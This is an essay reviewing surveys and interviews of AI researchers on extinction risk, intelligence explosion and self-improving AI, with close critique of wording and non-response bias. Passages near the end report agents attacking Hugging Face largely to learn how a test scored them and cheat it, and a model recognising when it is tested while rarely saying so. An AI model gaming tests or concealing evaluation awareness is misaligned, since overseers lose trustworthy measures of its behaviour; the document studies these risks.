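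AI Impacts, a California research group focused on existential risk, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 survey. The team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered $50 for a reply. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

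Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction. The 1,321 people who answered the most general one estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

A second group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome within 100 years, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. A third group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The third group's estimates are oddly high, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large (about 2.7 standard errors), and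 AI Impacts found a gap in the same direction in 2022.

The most likely explanation is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the question's wording. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. A survey that vividly described evolutionary risk could inflate estimates in the same way.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 authors from the same six venues, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

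The median doubled in fourteen months, but this is weak evidence of a large shift in opinion. The mean rose by about two points. People favour round numbers, so few answer 7% or 8%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents give at least 10%, even if most people have not changed their minds. In 2023, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. Different people also answered the two surveys.

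Individual answers vary far more than the averages do. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the median risk estimate for December 2024 as 10%, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. No single number represents the profession's view, but Hanania's conclusion that the field cannot agree on anything is too strong, since most respondents rejected both zero and near-certainty.

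### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them, without asking for probabilities. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations.

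Respondents were fairly optimistic. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Given a list of possible harms, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team valued the answers as a picture of present concerns, not as predictions. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 topics, with up to three topics per answer. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was mentioned by 3.4%, or about 126 people, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, meaning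 whether AI systems follow human values and instructions.

Worries about powerful AI appear under several topics. One respondent wrote that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", and the team classified this answer under safety, not existential risk. Existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) add up to 12.0%. The actual share of answers covering these topics could be lower, because a single answer could count under more than one.

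No topic in the published list names evolution, replication or self-improvement. The team created topics even for very rare answers, such as public participation, which covers 0.1% of responses, or about four people. If dozens of respondents had written about AI systems evolving, one might expect a topic for it. But the coders could have placed such answers under existential risk or alignment, so the list suggests but doesn't prove that evolution was rarely a top worry. The list also doesn't show how many respondents had come across the idea.

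About half of respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5% compared with 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). A researcher who has only seen arguments about dangerous AI that assume AGI may dismiss the evolutionary argument along with them, although it does not depend on AGI.

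### Other surveys of researchers and experts

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise three earlier surveys. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, surveyed 2,352 scientists and grouped them by their patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9%, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 0.2% of the scientists were indifferent, so low worry about extinction does not imply a lack of interest in AI's effects.

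The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 members. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritised AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 people whom it called AI experts. They were more optimistic about AI than the public but also wanted more regulation, as the public did. Neither result measures fear of a catastrophe. An engineer may want stricter rules because of faulty medical software, for example.

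People who specialise in AI risk give higher estimates in surveys. In February 2026, 59 people were surveyed at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and existential risk. Their median estimate of existential risk was 25%, two and a half times the median among published AI authors in December 2024. AI progress in the fourteen months between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but selection is the more obvious cause, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work on reducing it.

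*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts. Panel members in such studies usually revise their judgements after seeing those of others. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives estimates from what appears to be the same study. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% from AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% from cyberattacks and weapons, and 18% from concentration of power. These numbers look more alarming than those of AI Impacts, but a catastrophe here meant mass casualties or losses above $100 billion. A severe cyberattack could reach that threshold without bringing humanity close to extinction.

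In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and later checks their accuracy, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A death toll is easier to verify than "disempowerment", which respondents can interpret in many ways. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article describes the institute's polls as the best attempt so far to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes. The article concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high.

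Two small surveys by news outlets provide some further evidence. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others considered it low, and some thought too little was known to estimate it. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers in October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and most saw the main dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society.

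The table gives fieldwork dates where the organisers or later accounts supply them, and publication dates otherwise.

| Survey | People invited | Date | Replies | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third survey | Authors at six leading AI venues | Fieldwork October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
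| UCL | Authors of AI preprints | Fieldwork June and July 2024 | 4,260 analysed (4.3% of invitations) | The one thing that most worries you about AI | Existential risk 3.4%, alignment and control 4.0% |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | Authors at the same six venues | Fieldwork December 2024 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | Same as in the third survey | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard | Corresponding authors of AI articles | Published 2025 | 2,352 (8%) | Perceived risks and benefits | 40.9% see high risks and high benefits |
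| AAAI | Members of the society | Published 2025 | 475 | Research priorities and routes to AGI | 77% put a good balance of risks and benefits before AGI |
| Pew | People Pew called AI experts | Published April 2025 | 1,013 | AI's effects and regulation | More optimistic than the public, but want more regulation |
| Summit on Existential Security | Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Fieldwork February 2026 | 59 | Existential risk | Median 25% |
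| Delphi study | International experts | Published June 2026 | 272 | Probability of a catastrophe by 2030 | 21.5% from dangerous capabilities |
| Cybernews | Authors of AI papers | Fieldwork October 2026 | 103 | Pace of development | Nearly 40% want to slow it |

### Why a 5% risk is rarely the greatest worry

The AI Impacts median of 5% and the UCL share of 3.4% are compatible because they measure different things. The middle respondent in the AI Impacts survey gave a disaster a 5% probability, while 3.4% of the UCL respondents named that disaster ahead of everything else. If 100 researchers all put the risk of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation, the median would be 5% and the share would be zero.

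The low ranking is probably partly because the danger seems far off. A 5% risk over 100 years, if it were the same every year, would be about 0.05% a year, while misinformation and fraud are already common. In December 2024, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, so a danger that depends on such machines may have seemed remote to someone choosing a single worry.

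Distance is a poor explanation if researchers rank dangers by expected loss. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 2,000 annual risk of extinction amounts to an expected four million deaths a year, more than most of the harms on UCL's list could plausibly cause. That figure overstates the deaths implied by the survey, because the question also covered disempowerment that leaves people alive. Even so, researchers who believed their own 5% and ranked dangers by expected loss would mostly have put extinction first. Many researchers therefore rank dangers by some other standard, have little confidence in the 5%, or expect other people to deal with the problem. The surveys do not distinguish between these explanations.

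Grace and colleagues found the same gap in their sample between accepting a danger and giving it priority. They showed some respondents Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will do what people ask for instead of what they want. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Other respondents rated eleven possible AI scenarios, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

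The surveys therefore agree on more than their headlines suggest. In both, misinformation was among the leading worries and most respondents were hopeful. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought machines that surpass people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 55% of those asked thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, though a researcher can believe this and still see a serious risk.

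### Objections to AI Impacts' questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the 20,000 people whom AI Impacts contacted for a survey in 2023, but he declined to answer after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he objected because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, which he thought promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O’Donovan and colleagues add that the survey treats researchers as experts who can predict the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides the variety and uncertainty of their opinions.

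Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She writes that half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. She agrees that researchers' forecasts are unreliable, but argues that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

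Her reply refutes the claim that nobody worries, but it does less to show that 5% or 10% is what researchers really believe, because their forecasts depend heavily on wording. In December 2024, respondents gave even odds to machines outperforming people at all tasks by 2042, but those who forecast the automation of all occupations, a nearly identical event, gave even odds only by 2098. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on the question. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike.

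Grace doubts that AI researchers make this mistake, because someone who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally answer 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI give similar or somewhat higher figures. Careful thought should have lowered their figures if carelessness had inflated them. These are reasonable points, but people who think a lot about the subject may do so because it already worries them. The estimates are better evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously than of how likely they think it is.

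### Who did not answer

A survey suffers from non-response bias when the people who answer it differ from those who do not. With a response rate of 15% or less, this bias could matter more than the wording. AI Impacts' invitation described the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to take part. Grace reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey.

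Grace also checked whether worried respondents had raised the median. Only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest. Those who had thought about the subject a little or very little gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that strongly worried respondents did not produce the result. The check cannot show how many sceptics skipped the survey, as Dietterich did, because they are missing from every group in the sample.

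A simple calculation shows how much absent sceptics could change the result. Let d be the share of all invited researchers who declined because they dismiss the risk, and suppose that the rest of those who declined would have answered as the respondents did. The true median then lies at a lower point q in the respondents' answers, where

d + (1 − d) × q = 0.5

Grace considers it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. In 2023, 85% of those invited did not respond, so if 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who declined for this reason, they would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If the other non-respondents would have answered as respondents did, the median for everyone invited would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual responses. Grace reports that the answer there was still 5%, so the median would not change.

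Pulling the median down to 1% would take many more absent sceptics. In December 2024, 1% was the answer at the 25th percentile, so absent sceptics would have to make up a third of everyone invited. With a response rate of 10%, that means about 37% of non-respondents. The direct evidence against this is thin. AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain themselves, and only twelve did. Two of them mentioned the harm they expected from such research. If the true share were 37%, a random twelve would still include two or fewer such people about one time in eight.

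Other known biases are small or run in the opposite direction. Women responded to the 2023 survey at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often and gave higher estimates of the risk. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. The surveys therefore reflect academic opinion better than opinion at those companies.

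The lowest level on Grace's scale of prior thought about the subject carried the example "I can't remember thinking about this." A person who chooses it and then gives a 5% chance of extinction has probably formed the estimate on the spot. Such answers show that researchers do not find a disaster absurd when asked about it, but not that they have met any particular argument for one, least of all the argument about natural selection.

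### The same questions for the UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who began the survey. The 5,318 who finished make up 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 in the analysis make up 4.3%. AI Impacts uses the last figure, rounded to 4%, when it compares this UCL survey's response rate with its own 15%. The AI Impacts rate counts everyone who entered any response, but nearly all of them reached the end, so the different counting methods do not explain the gap.

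Grace also complains that the UCL team excluded a fifth of completed surveys and did not appear to report any effort to reduce non-response bias. The team's March 2026 paper partly addresses these complaints. In it, the team reports choosing recipients at random, sending two reminders, and keeping only responses from people who had ticked a consent box, which presumably explains the exclusions. But the team offered no payment and does not report comparing people who answered with those who did not. It accepts that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of the field.

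The open question's main advantage over AI Impacts' wording is that it does not suggest extinction to respondents. But it lets them name only one worry, so a researcher whose second-greatest worry is extinction counts the same as one who has never thought about it. The 3.4% is therefore a minimum for the share worried about existential risk, and the true share could be many times larger.

Every share also looks small because there are 50 topics. The published shares add up to about 137%, since some answers belong to several topics, so the average share is about 2.7%. Existential risk was slightly more common than that, and no worry reached 11%. Anyone who calls existential risk a fringe concern because of its low share would have to say the same of job losses, which only 7.1% named.

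The percentages also depend on how the team divided the answers. It separated existential risk from disempowerment, whereas AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment in one question. Combining them in the UCL list would give up to 4.4%, and including alignment and control would give up to 8.4%. These are still minorities, and the most common answers concern harm that people do with AI, so the team's conclusion that few researchers put existential risk first still holds. The team also claims that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, but a question about one worry isn't enough to support that.

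Both survey teams got results that fit their outlook. AI Impacts is interested in existential risk and found that many researchers take it seriously. The UCL team wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public, and found that most researchers concentrate on those harms too. This is a reason to read the survey questions closely, but it does not discredit either result, particularly as AI Impacts also found that misinformation was the most widespread concern.

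### Before and after the summer of 2026

The two large surveys are old by the field's standards. UCL finished its fieldwork before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI Impacts published its newest data more than eighteen months after collecting them. The fieldwork for both also predates the events that made loss of control a prominent public issue in 2026.

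OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An investigation described in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech publication SMARTmania, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to cheat it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September, warning that its staff believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

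Statements by staff of frontier labs help fill a gap in the surveys, but they are weak evidence of typical opinion. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and another at no less than 10%. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

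Cybernews ran its survey after these events, and its results are less dramatic than that summer's headlines. Almost half of its respondents (48.5%) expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, while 29.1% expected a bad one. Nearly 40% favoured slower development, close to the 35% of AI Impacts' respondents who said in 2023 that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Cybernews had only 103 respondents, so its estimate of support for slower development has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, even if the sample was random.

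Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The figure may come from the same Cybernews survey, combining those who want a complete stop with those who want a slower pace. If so, researchers may have become more cautious since 2023, but AI Impacts offered no option to stop and drew its sample differently. Putting the AI Impacts questions to a new sample from the same venues would better test whether the events of 2026 changed researchers' minds.

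## What do AI researchers think about AI that improves itself?

AI researchers disagree about whether AI that improves itself would cause an intelligence explosion. In October 2023, 29% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought the usual argument for an explosion was probably right, while 47% thought it was probably wrong. Researchers who already work on the subject are much more worried. These answers are the nearest available measure of opinion about evolutionary risk, but they concern something different, because a system can improve itself without having rivals.

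### The question about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has asked researchers about the same argument since 2016. The argument is that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technology advance more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents choose one of five ranges for the probability that the argument is "broadly correct".

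AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the answers for 2016 and 2022, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives those for 2023.

| Answer | 2016 (232 people) | 2022 (386 people) | 2023 (299 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
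| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

In all three editions of the survey, more respondents chose an answer below "about even chance" than above it, by 47% to 29% in the latest of the three. Grace and colleagues correctly point out that a majority chose "about even chance" or higher each time (51%, 54% and 53%), but a larger majority chose "about even chance" or lower (71%, 67% and 71%).

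Researchers' opinions barely changed between 2016 and 2023. Counting each answer as the midpoint of the chosen range gives an average probability of about 44% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. Yet between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers seem to expect AI to be able to take over research sooner than they did before, without having changed their views on what would follow.

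The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and was 70% in 2023. Belief in an intelligence explosion did not grow over that period, so it cannot explain the rise.

The wording makes the answers hard to interpret. The argument is only that the feedback loop "could" have this effect, so a respondent might accept it while expecting that it won't. Another might choose "unlikely" because she doubts that AI will ever do nearly all research, even though the argument is only about what would happen if it did. The question also covers technology as a whole, so progress would fall short of the tenfold standard if AI systems designed better successors every month but drug trials and building power stations took as long as before. The question doesn't mention danger, so some respondents who find the argument convincing may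 welcome the result.

AI Impacts asked other respondents two related questions, both supposing that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the median respondent also gave a 10% chance that there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty.

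A slow acceleration would give people more time to correct mistakes. It would also allow more rounds of copying, and a small advantage needs many rounds to spread through a population. Rejecting a sudden intelligence explosion is therefore not in itself a reason for researchers to reject evolutionary risk.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

The surveys record probabilities but not the reasoning behind them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers to explain their views. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five worked for other companies or non-profits.

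The interviews were about AI systems that contribute meaningfully to developing the most advanced models. A very good coding assistant could fit this definition. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

Seventeen researchers described a similar path towards AI that improves itself, in which AI tools first make human researchers faster, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole cycles of research alone. One professor expected that in the final stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would do all they could to remove people from the process.

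The most common worry, raised in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI. For example, if AI can help someone write malicious software, faster research would bring more capable malicious software sooner. In 17 transcripts, researchers feared that development would outpace regulators, institutions and human understanding. Researchers mentioned the concentration of power in six transcripts, the loss of jobs or of human relevance in six, and the commercial pressure to neglect safety in three. The paper's abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, which seems inconsistent with a count of six.

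Technical doubts about explosive growth were also common, appearing in 16 of the 25 transcripts, though only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Since 20 of the 25 researchers were worried, at least 11 must have been both worried and doubtful. It is reasonable to be both, because AI that only doubled the speed of research could leave regulators behind without the speed-up ever becoming self-sustaining.

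### What the doubters think would slow it down

Interviewees raised computing power as a possible limit on self-improvement in 11 interviews. An AI system needs chips to test its ideas, however many it has. Some thought engineers would overcome this limit by building more capacity, while others thought physical constraints might prevent explosive growth altogether. Data came up in five interviews. A researcher at a frontier lab, who saw few other limits, said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

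Many also doubted that AI would soon have good research judgement. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having ideas from running experiments, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student explained that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that language models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience find it hard to tell in advance which ideas are good. Two interviewees thought the hard part was checking ideas, since AI can already generate plenty of them.

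A frontier-lab researcher thought this obstacle might disappear suddenly. The researcher said that self-improvement needs a model that can evaluate and rank its own answers, which models could not do until recently. Once models crossed that threshold, research would no longer have to wait for people. Another frontier-lab researcher disliked this all-or-nothing picture and expected gradual change that people could observe as it happened.

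Much of this disagreement comes down to whether improvements get harder to find. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives the simplest model of the feedback loop. If C is the ability of AI to do AI research, and k is a constant, then

rate of improvement = k × C

The solution is exponential growth, C = C₀ × eᵏᵗ, where C₀ is the starting ability and t is time. In Lermen's model, automated researchers overcome slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware and diminishing returns. The interviewees raised nearly the same obstacles, so a doubter can accept the mathematics but reject that assumption.

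A small change to the equation shows how much depends on that assumption:

rate of improvement = k × Cᵃ

With a = 1, this is Lermen's model. With a below 1, returns diminish, so doubling AI's ability less than doubles its rate of improvement. Suppose that ability starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. If a = 1, improvement becomes ten times faster after 2.3 years (ln 10). If a = ½, the rate at time t is 1 + t/2, so this takes 18 years. AI improves AI in both cases, but only the first would meet AI Impacts' standard of a tenfold acceleration in under five years, if technology as a whole kept pace with AI research.

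Even Lermen's model is milder than some descriptions of an intelligence explosion, because its doubling time never shrinks. Progress in AI is already roughly exponential. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight. Together these make effective computing power double about every 3.7 months:

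1 ÷ (1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 3.7

He argues that automation would still be a different kind of change, since human researchers do not get faster or cleverer as their models improve. But the doubling time would keep shrinking only if a were greater than 1, meaning that each advance made the next one easier relative to the ability already reached. None of the surveys asked researchers about this condition, although it may be what divides them.

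### Why 20 out of 25 says little about the field

Field and colleagues looked for interviewees who knew the subject. They found seven by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", then writing to authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or argued for or against an explosion. Eight came from conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts made at the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains researchers in AI safety.

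The interviewers tried to include critics by asking participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, and they do not claim to have found a consensus. This gives a better range of arguments, but it cannot make the proportion of participants holding each view representative of AI researchers, because someone who studies image recognition and has never thought about self-improvement was unlikely to be invited.

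Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, which adds to the uncertainty. Twenty of them shared the worry, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other 157 shared it, to 97%, if all of them did. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with about 61% to 91% of the population sharing the worry.

The number may also be higher because the interviewers asked how automated research compared with other AI risks only after a long conversation about automated research. When the UCL team asked for one worry without suggesting a subject, only 3.4% of respondents mentioned existential risk. Field and colleagues also used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to sort interviewees' positions on several questions, including how serious they thought the risk was. The first author alone devised the categories for the other themes,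 with no second person's judgement to compare with his.

Differences in the samples and the questions may explain some of the apparent conflict between this result and the AI Impacts surveys. Eleven of the 25 interviewees worked at frontier labs or had done so, and the academics among them were more sceptical about explosive growth. AI Impacts' sample probably under-represents frontier labs, so we would expect its respondents to be more sceptical too. The questions also differ, and a researcher can consider automated AI research dangerous without believing that it would make all technology advance ten times faster.

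Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies, which had eight and five participants and dealt mainly with bottlenecks and forecasts. One of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem. Their interviews cannot confirm this because they left out nearly all the researchers who might not think about it.

### Worry about self-improvement is not worry about evolution

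The concerns that Field and colleagues list do not include selection among AI systems. Their interviewees could have raised it when asked openly about risks, or when answering an optional question about a proposed treaty that would ban AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. The treaty is relevant because an ecosystem scenario depends on unsupervised copying. But the objections in the paper concern such limits in general: a precise threshold may miss the real danger, inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, and a limit set too early could block useful work.

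The absence of evolution from the list is good evidence that it was not a common worry among these 25 people. Some of them may still have thought of it, since a concern that only one person mentioned might have been left out, or the first author might have placed it under a broader heading. If a group chosen for its interest in self-improvement rarely raises selection, researchers in other areas probably raise it even less, though this is an inference.

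Some interviewees came close to describing selection. One professor pictured automated research as an enormous search through the decisions that affect a model, guided by the model's own performance. Such a search produces variants and keeps the ones that score well, which resembles the breeder scenario. He offered it as a reason to think that AI could do a PhD student's work, not as a danger. The professor who expected companies to remove people from research was also describing how breeders might give up control, but he worried that researchers would become irrelevant.

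The most common objection to an intelligence explosion, that a shortage of chips will prevent it, may even strengthen the case for selection. If computing power is scarce, AI systems cannot all run as many copies as they otherwise could, so variants could compete for chips, and something has to determine which ones get them. In Harris's model of self-designing AI, people select among systems by making this decision.

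Other questions from AI Impacts also address the subject only indirectly. In 2023, about 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. According to Grace and colleagues, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to attain power. Selection might favour that trait, but training or deliberate design might too, and AI Impacts did not ask respondents why systems would have it.

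The passage by Stuart Russell that AI Impacts showed to respondents does give a cause, because it combines the warning about wrong goals with the thesis of instrumental convergence. In 2022, 58% of respondents called this problem at least very important, compared with 54% in 2023. AI Impacts has therefore measured opinion about both of the ideas that people most easily confuse with evolutionary risk. Neither result measures what researchers think about selection, and the 54% doesn't isolate opinion about instrumental convergence, since some respondents may have agreed only with the part about wrong goals.

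### Warnings and letters in 2026

Leaders of frontier labs expect AI research to be automated much sooner than the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 do. Those researchers gave AI a 50% chance of replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and of researching and writing one within 19 years, or by about 2042. Lermen reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen cautions readers to consider the source of such statements. Companies profit when investors believe that progress will be fast, but their staff also see unreleased models that academics do not.

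Lermen's own paper, from June 2026, illustrates what worries specialists in the subject. He imagines 10,000 AIs doing research, each producing 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, which adds up to nearly a trillion tokens per day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through 600 million words a week, or fewer than 100 million a day. The AIs would write about 10,000 times more than their overseers could read. The exact numbers are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off.

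He also argues that automation would speed up capabilities work more than safety work. A program can check whether code runs, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a system is honest. Models can also recognise when people are testing them. In tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, probes of its internal workings detected this in 29% of transcripts, while the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

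These dangers would exist even if each AI system had a single successor and no competitors. They would become evolutionary if automated researchers produced many candidate models and built the next generation only from those with the highest scores. Capabilities that are easy to measure would then spread, along with any hidden traits that came with them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly warn that people will judge evolving systems by their behaviour alone. Lermen worries about nearly all the elements of evolutionary risk, but he treats them as problems of measurement and oversight and does not make selection part of his argument.

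Lermen's paper is not independent evidence of how widespread the worry is. He works at MATS Research, MATS funded the interviews by Field and colleagues, and his paper cites their finding about 20 of 25 researchers. Both works come from a small community that formed around AI safety.

Better-known researchers also spoke out in 2026. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark helped write a paper on an intelligence explosion. Their standing makes it hard to dismiss the subject as a fringe interest. But signatures and author lists don't show what most researchers think, because nobody counts the people who read a letter and disagreed. A majority of just the authors AI Impacts could reach in 2023 would be 9,230 people. A missing signature doesn't show disagreement either, since many researchers never see a given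 letter, and others may support its aim but object to one sentence.

Bengio was among those who signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so a signature reveals little about the signer's reasons. Someone could sign it out of fear of engineered viruses or of runaway selection.

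Individual researchers have given more specific warnings. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, considers a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He listed manipulation through conversation, engineered viruses and cyberattacks as ways this could happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that once a system can rewrite itself, the goals people specified in training will no longer be the ones that matter. His argument is closer to an evolutionary one because traits change from one version to the next, but it concerns drift in a single system and doesn't depend on versions competing with each other.

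When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". But he also wrote that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so even he did not describe the worry as universal inside frontier labs.

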